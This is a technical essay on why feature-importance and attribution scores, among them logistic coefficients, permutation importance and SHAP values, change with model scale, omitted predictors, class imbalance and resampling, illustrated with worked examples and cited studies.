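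### The same problem in logistic regression

Social scientists faced an older form of this problem in logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of features. Leaving out a predictor that is unrelated to the others shrinks their coefficients in logistic regression, whereas in linear regression it doesn't change them on average. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, explains this by imagining a hidden continuous score behind each yes-or-no outcome. The score is the sum of the features' contributions and a random error, and the outcome is "yes" when the score is above zero.

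Nobody observes the hidden score, so its units are arbitrary. Logistic regression fixes them by setting the variance of the error to π²/3, or about 3.29. When a researcher leaves out an independent predictor, its contribution becomes part of the error. The true error variance rises, but the model still sets it to 3.29, so the whole scale shrinks. Approximately,

observed coefficient = full coefficient × √( (π²/3) / (π²/3 + omitted variance) ).

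The omitted variance is the variance of the missing predictor multiplied by the square of its coefficient. If it equals π²/3, the shrinkage factor is √(1/2), so a coefficient of 1.00 appears as about 0.71. In Mood's simulations, the shrinkage was slightly greater than the formula implies. When the missing predictor had a coefficient of 2 and a variance of 1, the average estimate was 0.61, while the formula gives 0.67.

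The shrinkage affects all the coefficients in a model equally, so their relative sizes remain informative, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable. If two hospitals fit the same model and one finds a smaller coefficient for age, age may matter less there, or the patients may differ more in ways the model doesn't include. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, proposed tests that adjust for this. As Mood notes, testing one specific coefficient requires assuming that at least one other has the same true value in both groups, which is often hard to justify.

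The shrinkage formula assumes that the predictors are independent across the whole population. This assumption fails if we add to the example classifier a second input z that, within each class, is independent of x and has the same distribution. The two inputs are then correlated across the population because both are higher among positives. The log-odds become 2x + 2z, and the coefficient of x stays at 2. When we leave out z, x picks up part of its effect, which exactly offsets the shrinkage.

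One remedy is to compare average marginal effects, the average change in predicted probability per unit of change in a feature. In one of Mood's simulated datasets, adding an independent predictor raised a coefficient from 0.626 to 1.005, but the average marginal effect barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.142. *Comparing logit & probit coefficients between nested models* (Williams and Jorgensen, 2022) shows a larger change in an example with two unrelated yes-or-no predictors, where adding one raised the other's coefficient from 2.17 to 4.50 while its average marginal effect stayed at 0.48.

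Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, developed a method for a related question: how much of a feature's apparent effect do other variables account for? It has three steps:

1. Predict each control variable from the feature of interest with linear regression, and keep the residuals, which are the parts that the feature doesn't predict.
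2. Fit a logistic regression with the feature and the residuals.
3. Fit another with the feature and the original control variables, and compare the feature's two coefficients.

The two regressions contain the same information and fit the data equally well, so their coefficients are on the same scale. Because the residuals are uncorrelated with the feature, the feature's coefficient in the second step includes everything the controls would otherwise account for.

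Karlson and colleagues applied their method to data on 8,167 American students. The uncorrected coefficient of family income for finishing high school fell from 0.935 to 0.386, or 58.7%, after they controlled for the student's ability and the parents' education. With their method, the fall was from 2.188 to 0.386, or 82.4%. Williams and Jorgensen found a larger gap between corrected and uncorrected results in data on the 2008 US presidential election. Adding controls seemed to reduce the coefficient for being white by only 8%, but the reduction was 39% with the corrected method.

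Karlson and colleagues dispute that average marginal effects solve the problem. In the student data, the average marginal effect of income was 0.170 with the residuals in the model and 0.104 without them, although the residuals are uncorrelated with income. This may be because uncorrelated variables can still be related non-linearly, whereas Mood's simulated predictors were fully independent. Williams and Jorgensen say that in their experience the two approaches usually differ only slightly. Average marginal effects are probably more useful for comparing classifiers, because they can be calculated for any model that outputs probabilities, while the method of Karlson and colleagues needs regressions fitted to the same sample.

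Another remedy divides each coefficient by the estimated standard deviation of the hidden score, which is √(variance of the predicted log-odds + π²/3). This resembles dividing attributions by the spread of the output, but the added π²/3 keeps the denominator away from zero. For the three classifiers above, it would turn the coefficients of x₁ into 0.47, 0.83 and 0.06. The weak classifier no longer looks strong, but the overconfident one still gets a higher score than the base classifier. The remedy worked well in the election data, where it also gave a reduction of 39%. It worked less well with the two unrelated predictors, where the standardised coefficient still rose from 1.02 to 1.22.

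Not everyone accepts that the original coefficients are misleading. Buis (2015) replied to Mood in a talk subtitled "Why we often can do what we think we can do". One defence of the coefficients is that they correctly describe how the odds change given the information in the model, and that they don't have to be interpreted in terms of a hidden score. This defence suits feature reliance quite well, because a classifier's log-odds are an observable output. When a classifier with more inputs has a larger coefficient for x, its log-odds do respond more to x. But x doesn't necessarily have a greater effect on the outcome or on the classifier's accuracy.

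### Comparing language models with tree models

Researchers have recently begun to compare attributions between language models and tree-based classifiers. The language model gets each row of a table as text and replies with a probability. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared four small open language models with LightGBM, a tree-based classifier, on predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences. It avoided the problem of scale by comparing only how the features ranked and the direction of their effects.

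Agreement between the language models and LightGBM was poor, with an average rank correlation of 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The direction of the effect matched for 55% to 60% of the features. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the language models classify very differently from LightGBM. That may be right, but the language models were weak classifiers, with average AUCs between 0.53 and 0.64, and the attributions were rough estimates from five reference points and four feature orders.

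*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) reports that three language models had smaller and more dispersed SHAP values than LightGBM, and interprets this as weaker dependence on the features. That interpretation is safe only if the models' outputs are on the same scale. By default, the standard SHAP software explains a LightGBM classifier's output in log-odds, whereas attributions for a language model that replies with a probability are in units of probability. Switching from log-odds to probabilities was enough to shrink the example classifier's attributions to about a seventh of their size. Even on a common scale, smaller values could just mean that the language models gave less extreme probabilities.

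*TabSHAP* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far a language model's whole distribution of class probabilities moves when a feature is removed. The divergence works for any number of classes and has a fixed maximum, so it gives different models a common scale. But it doesn't show the direction of the change, and it compresses effects when probabilities are near 0 or 1. In the triage example, the fall from 0.989 to 0.943 gives a divergence of about 0.009, compared with a maximum of 0.693.

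A fairer comparison of two models of different sizes would use the same examples and reference data for both, convert both outputs to log-odds, calibrate both on the same held-out labels, and fill in absent features the same way. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional method for this as the default for tree models, and it is also available for language models.

AlMarri and colleagues suggest calibrating language models with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a fitted slope and adds a constant. This should work for models that predict better than guessing, but two of their language models had AUCs of about 0.44 on the licence task, which is worse than guessing. The fitted slope for those models would probably be negative, which would reverse the sign of every attribution.

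## How does class imbalance change permutation importance?

When one class is much rarer than the other, permutation importance can fall even though the classifier depends on the feature just as much. This makes it hard to compare a model tested in a cancer clinic with one tested in a screening programme, where few people have the disease. The size of the effect depends on the performance measure, and under some measures importance rises instead.

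Class balance also affects a model's performance before any features are permuted. In a pooled analysis of published results, *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) found that the share of the largest class predicted a model's reported performance better than any other characteristic examined.

### The example classifier at 5% prevalence

At p = 0.05, the prevalence term in the example classifier's log-odds is ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.94. Predicting "positive" whenever the log-odds are above zero still produces the fewest mistakes, but x now has to exceed 1.47 instead of 0. With this cutoff, the classifier finds only 31.8% of the positives (its true positive rate) and mislabels 0.7% of the negatives (its false positive rate).

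| Measure | Drop at p = 0.50 | Clean and shuffled values at p = 0.05 | Drop at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.341 | 0.960 and 0.930 | 0.030 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.341 | 0.656 and 0.500 | 0.156 |
| AUC | 0.421 | 0.921 and 0.500 | 0.421 |

Accuracy gives every example the same weight, so negatives get 95% of the total. The classifier rarely mislabels them, even after shuffling, because it rarely predicts "positive" at all. For a classifier with one input,

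accuracy lost = 2p(1 − p) × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The factor 2p(1 − p) is 0.5 when the classes are equally common and 0.095 when one makes up 5%. If the threshold had stayed at x = 0, this change would have reduced the loss of accuracy from 0.341 to 0.065. The higher threshold reduces it further, to 0.030.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among positives and the accuracy among negatives. Weighting the classes equally removes the first effect but not the second. The higher threshold makes the classifier miss most positives even before x is permuted, so permuting x can't lower balanced accuracy as much.

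AUC avoids both effects. It uses no threshold, and it always compares one positive example with one negative, however many of each there are. The prevalence term adds the same constant to every example's log-odds, so it can't change which of two examples scores higher.

Correcting accuracy for chance makes the problem worse here. A classifier that ignores its input can reach 0.95 accuracy by always predicting "negative". With that as the chance level, the corrected score is (0.930 − 0.95) / (0.960 − 0.95), or about −2.1, on a scale where 0 should mean guessing. The score is negative because the shuffled classifier still labels 2.2% of examples as positive, and most of those labels are wrong. If we define chance as guessing "positive" at random for 2.2% of examples, the chance level is 0.930 and the corrected score is 0.

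A very good classifier can have lower accuracy than always guessing the majority class. In the course slides *Tree-Based Machine Learning Methods for Prediction and Variable Selection*, a random forest for glioma data finds all 94 cases of the rarer class but mislabels 95 of the other 786. Its AUC is 0.991, yet always predicting the larger class would produce one fewer mistake. Dividing a score by this model's chance-corrected accuracy would therefore mean dividing by a negative number.

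### Why random forests can miss real predictors

A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and tests it on the examples left out. A feature's standard permutation importance is the average rise in the trees' error rates on those examples after the feature's values are shuffled.

Janitza and colleagues explain why this score can miss real predictors when the classes are very unequal. A tree grown on such data predicts the smaller class only for a very specific pattern of feature values. Shuffling one feature is unlikely to give an example from the larger class that pattern, so the tree usually still classifies it correctly. Most examples from the smaller class are misclassified both before and after shuffling. Shuffling mainly affects the few that the tree gets right, because it can break the pattern that identified them. These extra mistakes are too few to change the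 overall error rate much.

They checked this explanation by calculating importance separately for each class in simulated data with 500 examples, 5% of them in the smaller class. Real predictors had clearly higher scores in the smaller class than in the larger one, and the overall scores looked much like those of the larger class. *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error* similarly reports much lower errors for the larger class.

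Janitza and colleagues propose instead replacing each tree's error rate with its AUC. A tree scores an example by the share of positives among the training examples in the same final branch, so the AUC can change when an example's score falls, even if its predicted class stays the same. The method skips any tree whose left-out examples all belong to one class, because the AUC can't be calculated without both classes.

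### The simulation and the RNA data

Janitza and colleagues compared the two scores on simulated data with 65 predictors, all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Fifteen had an effect, with means that differed between the classes by 1.00 for five, 0.75 for five and 0.50 for five. The other 50 were noise. The smaller class made up between 1% and 50% of the data, and the total sample was 100, 500 or 1,000. For each combination, they simulated 100 datasets and trained forests of 1,000 trees. They omitted the 1% setting at n = 100 because the smaller class would have had only one example.

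They graded each importance score by the probability that it would rank a random real predictor above a random noise predictor. This grade is also an AUC, but it compares predictors instead of examples. With equal classes, the error-based and AUC-based scores did about equally well. Both got worse as the imbalance grew, but the error-based score got worse faster. At n = 500 and a minority share of 1%, its grades varied around 0.5, so it could no longer separate real predictors from noise, while the AUC-based score still could.

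At n = 1,000, class imbalance hardly affected either score until the smaller class fell below 10% of the sample. At n = 100, a 10% share was already a serious problem, although both scores identified nearly all the strong predictors when the share was at least 20%. The choice of score therefore matters most for weak predictors and small samples.

The second test used real data on RNA editing in plants to predict whether a given site gets edited. The dataset had 2,613 usable sites, half of them edited, and 43 predictors, most of which recorded the nucleotides around the site. Janitza and colleagues added 43 noise predictors by shuffling a copy of each original one. On the balanced data, every original predictor had a higher average importance than any noise predictor, which supports treating the originals as informative. They then randomly discarded edited sites to create different levels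 of imbalance, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times at each level.

Both scores separated the two groups perfectly when edited sites made up 50% or 40% of the data. At 30%, the AUC-based score identified clearly more of the real predictors, and its advantage was largest between 5% and 15%.

Janitza and colleagues acknowledge that the AUC-based score does not correct the effect of class imbalance on the trees themselves. A tree grown on unequal classes may still make little use of a real predictor, and then shuffling that predictor changes little under any measure. They also kept the total sample size fixed in the simulation, so at n = 500, lowering the minority share from 50% to 1% cuts the minority class from 250 examples to 5. Some of the decline therefore comes from having too few minority examples to learn from. Keeping the minority class at 25 examples and adding more of the majority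 class would separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having few minority examples.

Their results also concern rankings within a forest. Even if a method ranks real predictors above noise in each of two forests, its scores may not be comparable in size between them.

### Later tests

*Random Forest Variable Importance-based Selection Algorithm in Class Imbalance Problem* (Nam and Han, 2023) describes a similar simulation with 15 real predictors and 15 noise predictors. Nam and Han ranked the predictors by importance over 100 simulated datasets and counted how many real ones landed in the wrong group (strong, moderate, weak or noise). With 50 examples and 20 times as many negatives as positives, the accuracy-based score misplaced 8 of the 15 real predictors and the AUC-based score misplaced 6. With 100 examples, the accuracy-based score misplaced 1 and the AUC-based score misplaced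 none. With 250 or more, neither score misplaced any.

The first setting has only two or three positives per dataset, too few for any measure to work well. The perfect results in larger samples are also less reassuring than they look, because pooling 100 datasets averages out much of the noise that a researcher with one dataset would face. The AUC-based score misplaced no predictors in any setting when Nam and Han duplicated positives before training. But copies of the same example could then appear in both a tree's training sample and its test set, which may overstate performance.

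Glamocak (2024), in *Feature importance in imbalanced binary classification with ensemble methods*, compared permutation importance with SHAP and with a score based on how well a feature's splits separate the classes, and described permutation importance as exceptionally discriminative. However, Glamocak judged the methods by the AUC of models trained on the selected features. This tests whether a score picks useful features, but not whether its size is comparable between datasets.

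Another response is to use an importance measure that doesn't depend on performance. Demaria (2025), in *On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings*, argues that error-based importance can overestimate features that favour the larger class, and recommends minimal depth, which measures how close to the top of a tree a feature first appears. She also proposes a stricter cut-off for datasets with many more examples than features. In a bank marketing dataset with 7.5 times as many examples in one class as in the other, the usual cut-off kept 16 features and the stricter one kept 8.

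These experiments compared cut-offs for minimal depth but did not test minimal depth against AUC-based importance. Minimal depth is also a poor basis for comparing reliance between forests, since it depends on how deep the trees grow and how many features are candidates for the top splits. One advantage is that it does not depend on the decision threshold. An ordinary forest and one with a threshold adjusted for imbalance kept the same number of features in all three of Demaria's datasets.

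### Class-specific scores, thresholds and reweighting

Researchers can also report importance separately for each class. In the example classifier at p = 0.05, shuffling x lowers accuracy by 0.296 among positives and by 0.016 among negatives. At p = 0.50, both numbers are 0.341. Class-specific scores show losses in the rare class that overall accuracy hides, but they still depend on prevalence, partly because of the threshold and partly because, at p = 0.05, a shuffled positive gets its new value of x from a pool that is 95% negative. Janitza and colleagues found that importance computed from only the smaller class was worse than AUC-based importance at identifying real predictors.

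Adjusting the threshold removes one of these effects. Demaria uses a rule that predicts the smaller class whenever its estimated probability is at least its prevalence in the training data, which maximises the sum of the accuracies in the two classes. Blagus and Lusa (2010), in *Class prediction for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, tested a similar rule based on the share of trees voting for a class. For the example classifier, Demaria's rule returns the threshold to x = 0 at any prevalence, and the drop in balanced accuracy returns to 0.341. But this measures reliance under a new decision rule, so 0.156 is the better figure for a hospital that uses the old threshold.

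A more general approach is to give all the test sets the same prevalence. Janitza and colleagues note that when every tree's test set has the same class proportions, the overall importance is the average of the class-specific scores, weighted by the class shares. It is tempting to replace those weights with the shares in a common target population. For a target of 20% positives, this gives the example classifier

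0.20 × 0.296 + 0.80 × 0.016 = 0.072.

If we instead resample the test set to 20% positives and then shuffle, the loss is 0.100. The results differ because the first calculation uses values of x shuffled in a population with 5% positives. Resampling before shuffling is better because the shuffled values then also come from the target population. At a target of 50%, both methods happen to give 0.156 for this classifier.

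Reweighting assumes that the populations differ only in their class shares. If a specialist clinic sees more cancers than a screening programme, and more advanced ones, matching the prevalence won't make the tumours equally easy to detect. Any remaining difference in importance may then come from the patients rather than the models. Weighting the classes equally also makes the results noisier when positives are scarce. In a test set with 50 positives and 950 negatives, each positive would count as much as 19 negatives.

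### F1, G-mean and precision-recall measures

Researchers often choose other measures for unequal classes. *Feature-based analysis of oral narratives from Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025) used balanced accuracy to score features that predict whether a child needs help with language. *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts* (2026) used F1, and *Computational Resource Optimisation in Feature Selection under Class Imbalance Conditions* used AUC for three types of model. Importance scores from such studies are not comparable, even if each measure suits its task.

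F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, also called the true positive rate. G-mean is the square root of the product of the accuracies in the two classes. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. With all three metrics, the importance of x for the example classifier is higher when positives are rare.

| Drop after shuffling x | p = 0.50 | p = 0.05 |
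|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.341 | 0.410 |
| G-mean | 0.341 | 0.415 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.422 | 0.488 |

The increases come from lower scores after shuffling. The shuffled classifier's F1 is 0.50 when the classes are equally common but 0.03 at 5% prevalence. Its G-mean also falls, from 0.50 to 0.15, because it labels almost everything negative and so misses nearly all the positives. The chance level for the precision-recall curve is the prevalence, since a random selection of examples contains positives in proportion to their share of the data.

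A lower chance level does not always increase the drop. When the example classifier's class means are 0.25 and −0.25, the precision-recall area falls by 0.126 at p = 0.50 but by only 0.036 at p = 0.05. AUC falls by 0.138 in both cases. Precision-recall measures are useful for judging how well a model finds rare cases, but differences in them can't be compared across class balances without further correction.

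The default metric for calculating importance can also change between software versions. Ishwaran and Kogalur maintain randomForestSRC, a package for the programming language R with a function for imbalanced classes. Their manual page *imbalanced.rfsrc* (2026) gives G-mean as the default metric for importance and recommends at least five times the usual number of trees. Later release notes on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, give the normalised Brier score as the default. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1.

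The normalised score still depends on prevalence. In the software output reproduced in the glioma slides, a Brier score of 0.25, the result of predicting 0.5 for everyone, becomes a normalised score of 1. Predicting the prevalence for everyone then gives a normalised score of 1 when the classes are equally common but 0.19 when positives make up 5%. Researchers who run the same code on the same data may get different importance scores if their package versions differ, so they should state which measure they used.

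### What AUC-based importance leaves out

The drop in AUC is the same at both prevalences for the example classifier because x is its only input. With more inputs, the drop can change with prevalence too. If we again add the second input z from the logistic regression example, the log-odds become 2x + 2z plus the prevalence term. The clean AUC is then 0.977 at any prevalence, but shuffling x lowers it by 0.187 at p = 0.50 and by 0.146 at p = 0.05.

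Shuffling draws new values of x from the whole test set. When the classes are equally common, these values vary widely and often conflict with z. When 95% of examples are negative, most of the new values come from negatives and are similar to each other, so they disturb the order of the examples less. This effect is modest compared with the fall in the accuracy-based score, from 0.211 to 0.030. Resampling both test sets to the same prevalence before shuffling removes the effect.

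A more common objection is that the AUC does not reflect the practical consequences of rarity. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* compares measures on datasets with 0.17% to 2.9% positives, and warns that the AUC can hide important differences between classifiers when false positives and false negatives have different costs. When the example classifier's threshold is x = 0, 84% of its positive predictions are correct at a prevalence of 50%, but less than 1% are correct at a prevalence of 0.17%. The AUC is 0.921 in both cases.

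This is a good reason not to choose a fraud detector by its AUC alone, but a weaker objection to using the AUC to compare reliance. If a reliance score changed whenever fraud became rarer, it would reflect the population as well as the classifier's behaviour. *Empirical Analysis of Performance Assessment for Imbalanced Classification* recommends using several measures, which is sensible when a study needs both to choose a detector and to compare reliance.

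### When the uncorrected score is the right one

Janitza and colleagues still recommend considering accuracy-based importance when the increase in the error rate is of interest. For example, a screening programme might use the example classifier, at its usual threshold, to test 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease. If a fault scrambles x, mistakes rise from about 40 to 70, with missed cases rising from 34 to 49 and false alarms from 6 to 21. The accuracy-based importance of 0.030 matches the 30 extra mistakes per 1,000 people, whereas the AUC-based importance of 0.421 does not show how many people the fault would affect.

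The programme might still count a missed case as more serious than a false alarm. If a missed case counts ten times as much, the fault adds the equivalent of about 163 false alarms per 1,000 people. The calculation should use the programme's actual prevalence and threshold, because changing either would change the number of people harmed.

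## How does class imbalance change Shapley attributions?

Shapley attributions don't use the true classes, but class imbalance can still change them in three ways:

- Every attribution measures a difference from the average prediction on the reference data, and that average is lower when the reference data contain few positives.
- A feature's overall score is an average over the explained examples, and when positives are rare, nearly all of those examples are negatives.
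- A model trained on imbalanced data, or on data that someone has rebalanced, may respond differently to its features.

Changing the reference data or the examples being explained can change a model's Shapley attributions even when the model stays the same. A difference in attributions is a change in reliance only if it comes from a change in the model.

### One slope, several scores

In the example classifier, the log-odds attribution of x is 2(x − mean x), where the mean comes from the reference data. This mean is 0 when the classes are equally common and −0.90 when 5% of the examples are positive, so a patient with x = 1 gets an attribution of 2.00 with balanced reference data and 3.80 with 5% positives. At 5% prevalence, the classifier gives this patient log-odds of −0.94, or a probability of 28%, with either reference set. Only the starting point to which the attribution is added changes,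 from −2.94 with balanced reference data to −4.74 with 5% positives.

The table gives the mean absolute attribution of x for each combination of reference data and explained examples.

| | 5% of explained examples positive | 50% of explained examples positive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of reference data positive | 1.72 | 2.72 |
| 50% of reference data positive | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The slope is 2 in every cell. A researcher who computed attributions on each hospital's own data would get 2.33 at the hospital where half the patients are ill and 1.72 at the one where 5% are, and might wrongly conclude that the second hospital's model relies less on x.

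With balanced reference data, both classes have an average attribution of 2.33, so the class mix of the explained examples doesn't matter. Balancing only the explained examples gives a higher average of 2.72, because with 5% positives in the reference data, positives average 3.84 and negatives 1.60. The two classes match under balanced reference data only because this example is symmetric. In general, each set needs the same class mix at both hospitals, but that mix doesn't have to be 50% positive. For example, if both hospitals resample both sets to 20% positives, they each get 2.04.

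The class mix can also change the ranking of features. Suppose the classifier gives a weight of 2.5 to another feature, u, which has a standard deviation of 1 and the same distribution in both classes. For instance, u might measure background noise that the classifier uses to correct another reading. The mean absolute attribution of u is 1.99 at any class mix. So x ranks above u when both sets are balanced and below u when both contain 5% positives, even though the model is the same.

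As positives become rarer, attributions shrink much more in units of probability than in log-odds. The score for x falls from a probability of 0.34 at 50% prevalence to 0.06 at 5% and 0.007 at 0.5%. In log-odds it can't fall below 1.60, because negatives still differ from each other however rare the positives are.

The online tutorial *Model interpretability* trained random forests on artificial data with 20 features, ten of them useful, and discarded positives until one was left for every 200 negatives. The mean absolute SHAP values of all the features dropped close to zero, whatever the size of the dataset. The standard SHAP software usually computes values for this type of forest in units of probability, which probably accounts for much of the drop.

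The tutorial tests two remedies, averaging over the positives only and rescaling the scores to add up to 1. Both separated the useful features from the useless ones again, provided there were enough positives, but neither makes the size of a score comparable between class balances. Averaging over positives overcorrects in the example classifier, where the average rises from 2.33 to 3.84 as prevalence falls from 50% to 5%. Rescaling discards the total, so the scores show only each feature's share.

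### Balancing the data for a clinical model

*Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2022) was an early proposal to balance both the reference data and the explained set. The researchers tested it on the intensive care records of 44,918 patients, 8.8% of whom died. A neural network predicted death from 21 measurements with an AUC of 0.827. They computed SHAP values using reference data with either 8.8% or 50% deaths, and using either the full explained set of 8,982 patients or a balanced subset of 1,579. The subset included every patient who died and equal numbers of survivors from each of three clusters of similar patients.

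In their first test, they plotted each feature's attributions and marked 14 points that broke the general trend, such as one that went against the tendency of old age to raise the predicted risk. Balancing the reference data removed 11 of them, and balancing the explained patients removed two more. They concluded that the last point, for a patient with a very high chloride level, was a real outlier.

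This evidence is weaker than it looks. A patient's attributions don't depend on which other patients are explained. If the reference data stayed the same, the last two points could therefore only have disappeared because the subset left those patients out. If the network added up separate contributions from each feature to the log-odds, new reference data would shift all of a feature's points equally and leave the outliers in place. The 11 corrected points must therefore reflect interactions between features, the output scale or errors in the software's approximation.

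In the second test, Liu and colleagues ranked the features by mean absolute attribution, trained new networks on only the top few, and compared their AUCs.

| Features kept | AUC, original class mix | AUC, both sets balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| 7 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 |

The largest gain in AUC was 0.014, with three or four features. With 12 or more features, the two rankings gave AUCs within 0.001 of each other. For comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the full network's AUC was 0.814 to 0.841, about 0.013 either side. Partial balancing didn't consistently improve AUC either. With four features, reference data containing 20% to 40% deaths gave AUCs of 0.748 to 0.756, no better than the 0.756 from the original mix.

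So balancing may have slightly improved the choice of the first few features, for one model on one dataset. The test doesn't show whether balancing makes attributions comparable between hospitals. The argument that it does rests on the arithmetic above, and requires only that the hospitals use the same class mix.

### Does a balanced reference describe anyone?

One objection to balanced reference data is that half the people in them are ill, which isn't true of any screening programme. If a patient asks why her risk is higher than other people's, the explanation should compare her with the people who attend screening.

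A patient with x = 1 gets an attribution of 3.80 when the reference population has 5% positives and 2.00 when it is balanced. Both values are correct, because each measures her distance from the average patient in that population. The 3.80 is therefore not an overestimate, although Liu and colleagues suggest that imbalanced reference data probably lead to overestimated attributions for the rarer class.

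With balanced reference data, the example classifier's starting point of −2.94 is the log-odds of disease before measuring x, and the attribution of 2x is the evidence that x adds under Bayes' rule. This split is exact here because the classes are symmetrical, but real models will match it only roughly.

Liu and colleagues trained their network with a weight of 0.92 on deaths and 0.08 on survivals, which gives the two groups almost equal total weight. In effect, the network learned to predict for a population in which about half the patients die, so balanced reference data are less artificial for it than for a network trained without weights.

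Balancing the classes also changes how the features relate to each other. In the two-input version of the example classifier, the correlation between x and z is 0.16 at 5% prevalence and 0.50 when the classes are balanced. The higher correlation changes how observational Shapley values divide credit between x and z, but it doesn't affect interventional values when the log-odds are a simple sum.

| Question | Reference data | Explained examples |
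|---|---|---|
| Why does this patient's score differ from the local average? | Local patients | This patient |
| What distinguishes this patient from healthy people? | Negatives only | This patient |
| How much does the feature move predictions in this clinic? | Local patients | Local patients |
| Do two clinics' models respond equally strongly to the feature? | The same examples for both models | The same examples for both models |

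If privacy rules stop the clinics from sharing examples, they can at least resample their own data to the same class mix. As with permutation importance, the patients within each class may still differ.

### When resampling changes only the intercept

Practitioners often rebalance the training data itself, by copying positives (random oversampling) or discarding negatives (random undersampling). If they choose which examples to copy or discard at random within each class, the distribution of features within each class stays the same on average. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds in the new sample then differ from those in the population by a constant, which we can subtract:

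corrected log-odds = model log-odds − ln( [s / (1 − s)] / [p / (1 − p)] ).

Here s is the share of positives in the training sample and p is their share in the population. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, apply this "prior correction" to the intercept of a logistic regression, the constant that the model adds to its weighted features. The user has to know p. Zelig, a statistics package that implements their method, can also weight the examples instead.

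Suppose we train the example classifier on a balanced sample from a population with 5% positives. Its log-odds are 2x, so it gives a patient with x = 1 a probability of 88%. Correcting for the 5% base rate subtracts 2.94 from the log-odds, which lowers the probability to 28% but leaves the slope at 2.

The correction does not change log-odds attributions, because it lowers the prediction and the average prediction by the same amount. Attributions in probabilities do change. On data with 5% positives, the mean absolute attribution of x is 0.22 for the uncorrected classifier and 0.06 for the corrected one. A researcher comparing a rebalanced model with an ordinary one should therefore use log-odds, or correct the probabilities first.

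### When resampling also changes the slopes

Even random resampling can change a model's slopes if the model is too simple for the data. For example, a logistic regression might fit a straight line to log-odds that curve. The line fits best where most of the data lie, and resampling changes where that is. Weighting the examples back to their true shares makes the line fit the real population again. Subtracting a constant from the log-odds can't do this because it leaves the slopes unchanged. Undersampling also throws away data, which makes the slopes noisier.

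SMOTE, a popular oversampling method, changes the data within the positive class by creating each new positive at a random point on the line between an existing positive and one of its nearest positive neighbours. When positives are scarce, these neighbours may be far apart. In the extreme case, the pairs are effectively random, and the variance of x among the synthetic positives falls from 1 to 2/3. If these positives dominated their class and followed a roughly normal distribution, the slope of the log-odds at x = 0 would be 2.5 instead of 2, and it would vary with x, so no constant correction could undo the change.

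In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Zewen Liu (2026) tested the prior correction on gradient-boosted trees trained with SMOTE. Across five public datasets, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Recalibrating on held-out labels reduced the gap to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that the prior correction did not reduce the gap because SMOTE distorts the positive class instead of changing only its share.

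The results also suggest a simpler explanation. The gap for boosted trees was already 0.082 without resampling, so SMOTE had barely worsened their probabilities. If the predictions shifted less than the formula assumes, subtracting the full amount would introduce a new error. On one dataset, the correction raised the gap from 0.035 to 0.082.

### Does resampling change the ranking of features?

Zewen Liu also checked whether SMOTE changes which features a model uses. On a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, the mean absolute SHAP values of boosted trees trained with and without SMOTE had a rank correlation of 0.96. The top features stayed in the same order, with roughly the same SHAP values. Liu concludes that SMOTE largely preserves what the model has learned, but presents this as an initial check on a single dataset.

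The test was also an easy one, because the larger class was only 2.3 times as big as the smaller one, which had 300 examples. A test on another of the paper's datasets, which has 34 positives and an imbalance of 70 to 1, would have been far more demanding. Undersampling that dataset left about 50 training examples and raised the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.008 to 0.395. The gap was nearly the same, 0.397, for a control model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size, so the shortage of data was the main problem.

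In *K-IPO*, Tyrovolas, Sofotasios and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite view, that oversampling can distort importance rankings and needs a safeguard. Their method generates synthetic positives in batches, ranks the features again after each batch, and accepts the batch only if the new ranking is close enough to the original. It ranks features by the ANOVA F-score, which compares the difference between a feature's class averages with its variation within the classes. It measures closeness with Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.

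Across 20 datasets, using an ordinary version of SMOTE suited to each one, tau ranged from 0.33, where about a third of the pairs had swapped order, to 1.00, which is perfect agreement. K-IPO raised the lowest tau to 0.84 and had the best or joint best tau on every dataset. This is expected because K-IPO rejects any batch that lowers tau too far.

The F-score, however, describes the data rather than what a model relies on. It can also change when nothing has distorted the classes. Suppose features A and B both have class averages one unit apart. The variance of A is 1 in both classes, while the variance of B is 0.8 among negatives and 2 among positives. With 5% positives, the average variance of B within the classes is 0.86, less than A's, so B ranks first. Copying the positives until the classes are equal in size raises B's average to 1.4, so A ranks first. Some of the drift that K-IPO prevents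 may therefore be a harmless result of the new class shares.

In a separate test with trained models, Tyrovolas and colleagues measured how far the top features of three kinds of classifier overlapped with those chosen by several statistical filters. K-IPO scored highest on 15 of the 20 datasets. However, they tuned K-IPO's settings for each dataset using a score that included this overlap, while the competing methods kept their default settings. They also didn't include models trained without oversampling, so the results don't show how much oversampling changed a model's reliance on its features. On that question, they cite Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2024), who compared models before and after balancing and found changes in behaviour that the usual performance measures miss.

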